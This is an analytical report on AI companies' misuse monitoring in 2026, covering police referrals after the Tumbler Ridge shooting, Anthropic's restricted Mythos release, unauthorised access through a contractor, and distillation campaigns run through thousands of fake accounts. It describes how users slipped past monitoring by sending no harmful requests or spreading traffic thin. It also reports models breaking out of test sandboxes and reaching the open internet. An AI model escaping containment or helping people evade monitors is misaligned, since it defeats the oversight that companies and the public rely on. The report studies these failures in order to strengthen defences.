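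Some harms are much easier to detect at this scale than others. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A match requires little interpretation and no judgment about what the user intends to do next. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports to the center for the same period, or about 700 a day.

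In a 2025 passage that Al-Sibai quoted, OpenAI described the people who reviewed users' plans to harm others as "a small team". The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police at that time, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Some employees wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

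In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made over 200 referrals. That is at least 27 times the earlier rate, which is hard to explain by growth in the number of users alone. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many users it had monitored to find them. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is now finding many more dangerous people or reporting many more harmless ones.

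Two of the known cases are a little more informative. In one, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the local police. The man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

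Brazilian police arrested a farmer after OpenAI sent a tip that reached them through the FBI and Brazil's Ministry of Justice. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators who had to decide whether to detain him had less information than OpenAI's own reviewers.

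Anthropic has also reported users. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals to the police within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for making them.

Police can also ask a company for a user's data, but they first have to suspect the user. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those ten.

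### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

The case shows what can happen after a monitor flags the right person, but it reveals little about vetting because she was an ordinary consumer. Over several days in June 2025, she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. After the attack, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy told Canadian ministers that the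 company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

In June 2025, then, the limit was human judgement about what to do. The software found the account, people read the conversations, and enough of them were worried to argue about it. More reviewers or a better classifier would probably not have changed the decision. It may have been more defensible at the time than it looks now, since many people who write about shootings never hurt anyone, but outsiders can't easily assess whether it was. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and that the company has gone to court to challenge the order.

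Detection did fail later. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who open a new account after a ban, but it found the attacker's second account only after her name became public. A ban that a user can get around may even leave the company worse off, because its reviewers lose track of someone they already had reason to worry about.

There may have been a more serious failure. According to a Mother Jones investigation summarised in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026), ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting and helped her solve a problem with them. If this is right and any of those conversations took place after the June ban, the model's refusals and the monitoring both failed on an account whose owner OpenAI had already judged too dangerous to keep as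 a customer.

OpenAI's main change was to its criteria for referring users. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these rules the company would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems are.

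OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before her letter, so the new version may have existed before the attack. The letter does not mention applying it to accounts the company had already banned. Rechecking those cases would have been a fairly easy precaution, because reviewers had already picked them out from hundreds of millions of users.

The Florida case is a weak test of the new criteria because the man named his victim, his weapon and his deadline, so the old rules would probably have covered him too. The harder cases are people who reveal only part of a plan, or who have no plan yet. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a deeper investigation for these, with a structured risk assessment, but only for a limited subset of cases.

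Since October, OpenAI has also been planning responses that don't need a reviewer. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A mistaken pause does much less damage than a mistaken police visit, so the company can tolerate more errors. But a pause is also much less likely than a police visit to stop somebody who already has a gun.

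The number of users affects how low OpenAI can set the threshold for telling the police. Suppose that with a lower threshold, OpenAI wrongly reported only one user in 100,000 each year. With 500 million users, it would send the police to 5,000 innocent people a year, while with 500 users it could expect one such mistake in 200 years. After the attack, CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, observed that no clear law sets this threshold. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called it unacceptable for companies to decide alone.

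A company with a small, identified group of users could probably have prevented the second account, but it might not have made a better decision in June. About a dozen people had already considered the case, which is more attention than most companies could give a flagged user, even in a group of 500.

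## What did the restricted release of Claude Mythos achieve?

Members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, found more than 100,000 software flaws in about four months. Outsiders can check only the project's work on free software, which is a small part of the total. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported in free software have no known patch yet.

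### Why Anthropic held the model back

When Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

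Anthropic did not have safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from using the model for such work, and in May it wrote that no other company had them either. It also expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, perhaps with less care. Withholding the model from everyone would have kept it from attackers, but would not have protected against those other models. Anthropic therefore gave it to organisations whose software many others depend on, and planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model in the meantime.

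### The first 50 partners

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. Anthropic described the more than 40 others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of free software could apply through a separate programme.

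A year earlier, IAPS had also given Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike as examples of good candidates for this kind of access. Anthropic had little reason to suspect such organisations of planning an attack, so the main danger was a malicious employee or a stolen login.

Partners could use Mythos to search their own code and open-source software for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Those attacks need working exploits, so a version that only wrote patches would not have been enough. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

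Anthropic set no security conditions for partners in its April announcement. In June, it began requiring new members to meet security conditions before they got access, but it did not list those conditions. It has published detailed conditions, such as replacing API keys every seven days, only for the Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing in October.

### What the partners found

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

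Mozilla's result is more informative than most because it covers repairs as well as discoveries. Using Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, which would explain part of the increase.

The totals have since grown. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of free software had found another 5,500 by October. The 129,000 includes flaws of every severity. About 33,000 of them have been high or critical so far, which is the better figure to compare with the 10,000 from May. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only a limited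 number of partners answered its survey. That estimate may be too high, since the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

### How much of this was the model?

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that Anthropic had praised together. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partners received.

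The UK's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model did better than earlier ones, most clearly in simulated multi-step attacks, though models were already improving quickly.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, because no benchmark was hard enough to show the difference. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, put the June figure at about 1,300, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But the partners had also just received a very large budget to search for flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones if run on the same budget.

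Some evidence supports this. The startup AISLE claims that even small published models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is probably easier than finding it among millions of lines. Mythos Preview also found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

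Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Even so, outside reviewers who checked 1,752 flaws in free software that the model had rated high or critical agreed with the rating for only 62% of them.

This evidence supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model better than it supports the claim that defenders needed this particular model. The clear improvement was in writing exploits, the skill an attacker would most want. Defenders could already do much of the searching for vulnerabilities with models anyone could buy.

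### Checking and patching became the bottleneck

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 free software projects itself. After the model flags a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and reassesses how serious it is. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it, the project's maintainers get a detailed report. The maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, then have to write and release a patch. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

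Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for this work shows how far the later steps lag behind. The table compares the dashboard's figures from May and November. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in free software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
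| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing new. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because Anthropic misses some patches in its count and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check describe flaws that don't exist. But the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and only 1,862 reports had gone out after their checks, partly because nobody had time to send the rest.

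VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account, reporting only 217 flaws fixed, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against the dashboard and found that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The dashboard's figure of 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products in the same post.

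VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is more convincing. Anthropic now offers free software projects a scanner, and maintainers can ask to receive its reports unchecked. Of 34 such reports that curl has published, its maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about 17% of the total. curl is an unusually hard case, because other tools had already found most of its flaws. Even so, its maintainers had to read and reject about three reports for every minor flaw they confirmed.

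Companies can patch flaws much faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. They were using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, while flaws in open-source software usually have to be fixed by volunteers. So a stronger model may improve security less than paying more people to check reports and write patches.

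### How long does the head start have to last?

A few months is enough to patch a single flaw and get the patch to users. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. At the industry rate that Landolt and colleagues used, a patch then takes about nine weeks to reach all of a program's users. The total is about eleven weeks, plus the time to check and report the flaw. This is close to the usual industry convention, under which people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or around 45 days after a patch comes out.

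Clearing the backlog takes far longer. A project that receives 50 reports at once and can handle two a month will still be working on them two years later. To use a fixed head start well, a company therefore has to find the serious flaws first and help the people who repair them.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have models of this class within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. By then, the first partners would have had Mythos Preview for eight to 14 months, while an organisation that joined in October would have had a Mythos model for only two to eight months.

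Epoch AI's estimate gives a similar date. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, an ordinary leading model would catch up in about November. At least one rival appears to have caught up. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can complete a whole attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of its attempts. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. The comparison is rough because the two companies' scores come from different tasks, although the test's developer had told Epoch AI that earlier scores were comparable.

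OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, so this isn't the unguarded release that Anthropic feared. But how long defenders stay ahead no longer depends on Anthropic alone.

VulnCheck's count of duplicates may be another sign that the lead is shrinking. In early September, Anthropic's ledger listed two findings that someone else had already reported, and by November it listed about 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely other people are to discover them first. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so late bookkeeping could account for much of the increase. If VulnCheck is right, though, some of those people may be attackers, who would not report what they found.

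### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Many work in power, water, healthcare or communications, or make software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic chose them because an attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

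In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the 200 members would be 0.2% of that group.

A week later, Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing members, and the public got the same model, with full safeguards, under the name Fable 5. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. After the US government's suspension ended, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

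Anthropic reached more defenders without giving them the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how, from August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Security companies are building Mythos 5 into their own products in the same way. This is a sensible way to serve many users, because Anthropic doesn't have to trust each of them with everything the model can do. But it must be sure that customers own the code they scan, since an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws in someone else's program.

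In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and moved the existing members to its least restricted tier. Security teams could then apply for Mythos 5.1 instead of waiting for an invitation. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model scored 76% on CyScenarioBench, up from 62% for Mythos 5.1, and was less likely to break out of isolated test environments. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

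It is unclear how many organisations have access now. Anthropic describes the users of Mythos 5.2 only as "a set of vetted organizations". The number is probably well above the 200 in June, since teams can apply and life scientists have their own programme.

### Did it make software safer?

The restricted release certainly achieved some of its aim. Mozilla's 271 repairs and the 629 patches to free software fixed real security flaws. One was in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate. The partners have probably repaired many more flaws in their own products, but, as Cornelißen notes, outsiders can't see what a company like Microsoft finds and quietly patches.

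It is much harder to show that attackers now succeed less often. When Anthropic (2026) announced a wider security effort in October, it conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". No one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, or to nobody.

VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic and found that attackers have exploited only two of them. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic implied. But a successful programme would produce the same result, because defenders would have patched the flaws before attackers could use them. The rate is also not unusual, since VulnCheck's July figure for all flaws found with AI was about 1%, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. The low rate may not last,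 because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation too.

### What Anthropic has not published about monitoring

Anthropic's announcements about Glasswing in April, May and June describe what partners found but not how Anthropic monitored the partners. The 30-day retention rule began only with Mythos 5, and Anthropic has not explained what records it kept of the first partners' work in the two months before that. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a new member in September, makes access subject to "ongoing monitoring".

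Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious activity on Mythos models, even though some people had accessed Mythos Preview without permission. But it has not published how many of the partners' sessions its systems flagged, how many its staff read, or whether it ever cut a partner off, so nobody outside the company can tell how much misuse its monitoring would have caught.

People can't have read more than a small fraction of the partners' work. At Mythos Preview's prices, $100 million buys 800 billion tokens of output, which would take about 40 million hours to read at an ordinary speed. Even if the partners used only 1% of that, 200 full-time reviewers would have needed about a year to read it.

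## Does restricted access stay with the people it was given to?

Restricted access does not always stay with the people it was given to. A group that Anthropic had not approved began using Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it and continued for at least two weeks. Close monitoring relies on each account being used by a known person or team. That is not the case when a contractor lets in outsiders or a thief uses a stolen key. Even in normal use it is doubtful, because an approved organisation may have thousands of people and automated agents using one account.

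### The group that got into Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos regularly since 7 April. The forum was a Discord channel for people seeking information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the forum's members supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

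SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos worked for a contractor that does evaluations for Anthropic. The group combined this person's access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to work out where the model was. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the methods as ordinary and well known.

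Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected its own systems. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said that the group reportedly still had access.

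The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the group used the model to build simple websites and did no hacking with it, partly to avoid detection. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group had access for at least fourteen nights, and a group with worse intentions could have done serious harm in that time. In Anthropic's own tests, some engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning.

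Later accounts have added little. In September, Anthropic said it had found no malicious activity on Mythos models, which fits the description of a group building websites. But none of the misuse cases in its September report involves Mythos Preview, so the report doesn't explain how the group gained access or when Anthropic found out.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had gained access to Mythos, China already had too. He inferred this from how easily the group got in and offered no direct evidence. A June headline in Punto Informatico, *Anche la Cina ha avuto accesso a Mythos di Anthropic?* ("Did China also have access to Anthropic's Mythos?"), raised the same possibility. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts by Chinese AI companies to copy Mythos Preview. That is only partly reassuring, because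 copying a model takes a huge number of requests, while a spy could make a few requests without drawing attention.

### Why didn't monitoring reveal it sooner?

It isn't publicly known when Anthropic first noticed the group. Its statement said it was investigating a report, which suggests that the company learned of the access from Bloomberg. If it had noticed earlier, it would probably have ended the access before anyone could give a reporter a live demonstration.

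The most likely explanation is that the monitoring looked for harmful requests and the group sent none. Greenblatt's scheme catches attackers because they have to send many harmful requests, so someone who sends none can keep using the model indefinitely.

Even a person reading every request might have missed the group, because the requests may have matched the work the contractor was given access to do. The contractor's job was to test models, and building a website is a reasonable way to test a model that writes code.

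Anthropic may also have monitored its suppliers less closely than its partners. The Next Web blamed a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the supplier's controls. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic has not published what it recorded about either group in April.

Catching harmless but unauthorised use requires checking who is using the account, as well as what they ask for. The contractor was better placed to do this than Anthropic because it knew which of its staff were supposed to use which model.

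### When the user is an organisation

Lindner was not surprised by the leak. He thought thousands of people probably had access at the 40 or so companies Anthropic had approved, and that each additional company made a leak more likely.

A rough calculation supports him. If each organisation gives the model to 100 people, and one person in 10,000 gives an outsider access each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations. With 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in June, it is about 86%. The true rate is unknown and may well be higher for a model that so many people want to try.

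Misuse is also harder to recognise when many people share an account. An employee's 20 suspicious requests may stand out on a personal account, but not on a shared one where colleagues and agents send 50,000 requests the same week. The shared account's normal use is also so varied that a stranger's requests may not look unusual. A report on the account covers a whole department, so a reviewer who finds something worrying has to ask the organisation who did it.

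The AI company may also hesitate to act. Suspending one person's account causes little disruption, but suspending a hospital group's only account stops the group's security work because of one employee. Anthropic or OpenAI might reasonably wait for stronger evidence, which gives a real attacker more time.

A stolen key creates the same confusion even when no employee is dishonest. Anthropic's September report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took victims' AI API keys from the victims' software suppliers, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

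These criminals were using ordinary Claude models, not Mythos. But the theft supports the Cyber Verification Program's seven-day limit on API keys, which would have made the stolen key useless within a week unless the thieves could also steal its replacement. A week is still a long time for such attackers. In another attack, one of them collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

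### One company behind thousands of accounts

On services open to everyone, one user can also have thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly copying Claude's abilities by collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The companies were using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

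In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. Either the copying increased sharply over the summer, or Anthropic had at first missed much of it. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026).

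The September report covers seven companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
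| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. O'Gara had assumed ten a day for an ordinary chatbot subscriber, so the volume from one of these accounts would not have looked odd.

The content could be just as misleading. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek were both passing their own customers' questions to Claude and presenting its answers as if they came from their own models. DeepSeek passed on requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. These customers probably didn't know they were using Claude, and Anthropic would have learned nothing about them by identifying the account holder.

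Anthropic says that all the campaigns targeted publicly available models, so they are mainly evidence about large, open services. An attacker could not add 20,000 fake accounts to a programme with 200 vetted members.

A cap on users also slows copying. At their peak, Alibaba's accounts each sent about 860 requests a day. At that rate, an organisation with 75 users would need more than six years to collect 151 million exchanges. But it would need less than two months to match Zhipu's 3.4 million. Anthropic's research also found that copying can work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

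Vetting can fail here as well. MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to it, so a check of business registrations alone might have approved the company. In February, Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and startups among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Any programme that offers security researchers extra access is likely to attract the same people.

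Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisations behind them instead of banning the accounts one by one. It can also require an identity check when it suspects abuse, so most customers don't have to complete one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its newer methods have cut the amount of data these organisations collect by about 90% to 99%.

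Some of these defences work without identifying anyone. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training a copy than the full reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许). Because of these defences, Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and it sometimes blocks honest customers' requests and charges for them anyway.

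### Which controls would help?

A programme for trusted users can require more of its members than a public service can. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak already require some of the obvious controls.

| Control | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Access tied to individuals | Named teams and a cap on users in the two higher tiers | Specific user IDs, and physical security keys for individual members |
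| Approved devices or networks | No apparent general requirement | Approved internet addresses for API requests to GPT-6 Cyber |
| Records kept by the member | An option under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | An option for projects with zero data retention |
| Outside audits | No apparent general requirement | No apparent general requirement |
| Limits on passing access to others | A member's customers may receive only reviewed results | OpenAI's written consent before a member shares logins or keys with outsiders |

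When each person has their own login, a report on an account describes one person, and the company can suspend that person without stopping everyone else's work. A physical security key for each employee is fairly cheap. Agents are harder to secure this way because they often run when nobody is there to tap a key. An organisation can give each agent its own API key and make a named employee responsible for it, but then it has many more keys to manage. Under Anthropic's seven-day rule, an organisation with 100 agents would have to replace keys at least 5,200 times a year. Software can replace them automatically, but anyone who breaks into that software may get all the keys at once.

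Restricting access to approved networks protects against stolen keys, but it is inconvenient for staff who travel or work from home. It might not have stopped the Discord group, which reportedly came in through the contractor's own environment, so its requests could have reached Anthropic from an approved network.

The member's own records would probably have been more useful in that case. If the contractor had logged which employee started each session, Anthropic could have compared that log with the requests it received. Any request that matched no employee's session would have needed an explanation, even a request to build a simple website. This check works less well if the insider starts the sessions and lets friends use them. The logs would also contain details of unrepaired flaws, and a small security firm may have nobody to protect them.

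Audits can show whether members follow these rules. If two auditors spent a week at each of 200 organisations every year, the company would need about nine full-time auditors. That would cost much less than reading what all the members do. An annual visit would probably not have caught a group that had been there for two weeks, but it might have shown that a contractor's staff could reach a model they had no reason to use.

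A company can also extend its rules to suppliers, who may have access to a model without being members of any programme. Suppliers caused Anthropic trouble more than once in 2026. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, and that the same outside partner had built all four. Stricter rules make evaluations slower and more expensive, and may drive away small firms with useful skills. But a contractor with weak security can let others gain access to a model even when every member has been carefully vetted.

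The continuous monitoring that Anthropic now requires of some outside testers might also expose an unauthorised user. But Anthropic designed that rule mainly to stop a model from escaping, rather than to stop people from gaining unauthorised access, as happened in April.

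## What does a trouble-free trial show about release to everyone?

A company that gives a model to a small group and sees no misuse has learned little about how often the public would misuse it. If 200 people use the model for a month without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% of users a month. On a service with ten million users, that would be 150,000 people. Choosing trusted users makes the trial even less informative, because it leaves out most of the people who would attack the model.

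### The rule of three

Suppose each user has a probability *p* of causing a serious incident during the trial, independently of the others. The chance that *n* users cause none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, the trial would have had at least a 95% chance of producing an incident. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on *p* after a trial with no incidents, and call this the rule of three.

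| Users without an incident | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a group this size includes a one-in-a-million attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.005% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 63% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 95% |

If one user in a million would try to build a biological weapon, a trial group of 200 would almost certainly not include one. The company would need about three million users without an incident to bring the upper bound on that rate down to one in a million, and by then it would have released the model widely.

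Drug companies face the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulators require them to use the rule when a suspected side effect did not appear in a trial, and that the rule also works for subgroups. If 40 of the 200 users are biologists, for example, the bound for biologists is 7.5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to AI. If a company's monitors would notice only one serious incident in ten, the bound for 200 users rises from 1.5% to 15%. A one-month trial will not reveal the result of a six-month project.

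The bound is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations, and recommend combining the trial's result with what people already know. It would be unreasonable to hire enough reviewers for 150,000 attackers just because the trial had 200 users. But prior knowledge also makes a small trial weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the company already estimates that one user in 10,000 intends serious harm, and is as sure of this as if it had observed 10,000 users. After 200 more users without an incident, its estimate falls only to about one in 10,200.

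### Forecasting rare failures of the model

Three hundred requests from one honest person are evidence about only that person's intentions, so counting requests instead of users can make a trial seem more reassuring than it is. If 200 people send 300 requests each and none are harmful, applying the rule of three to the requests gives an upper bound of one harmful request in 20,000, even though the trial provides evidence about the intentions of only 200 people.

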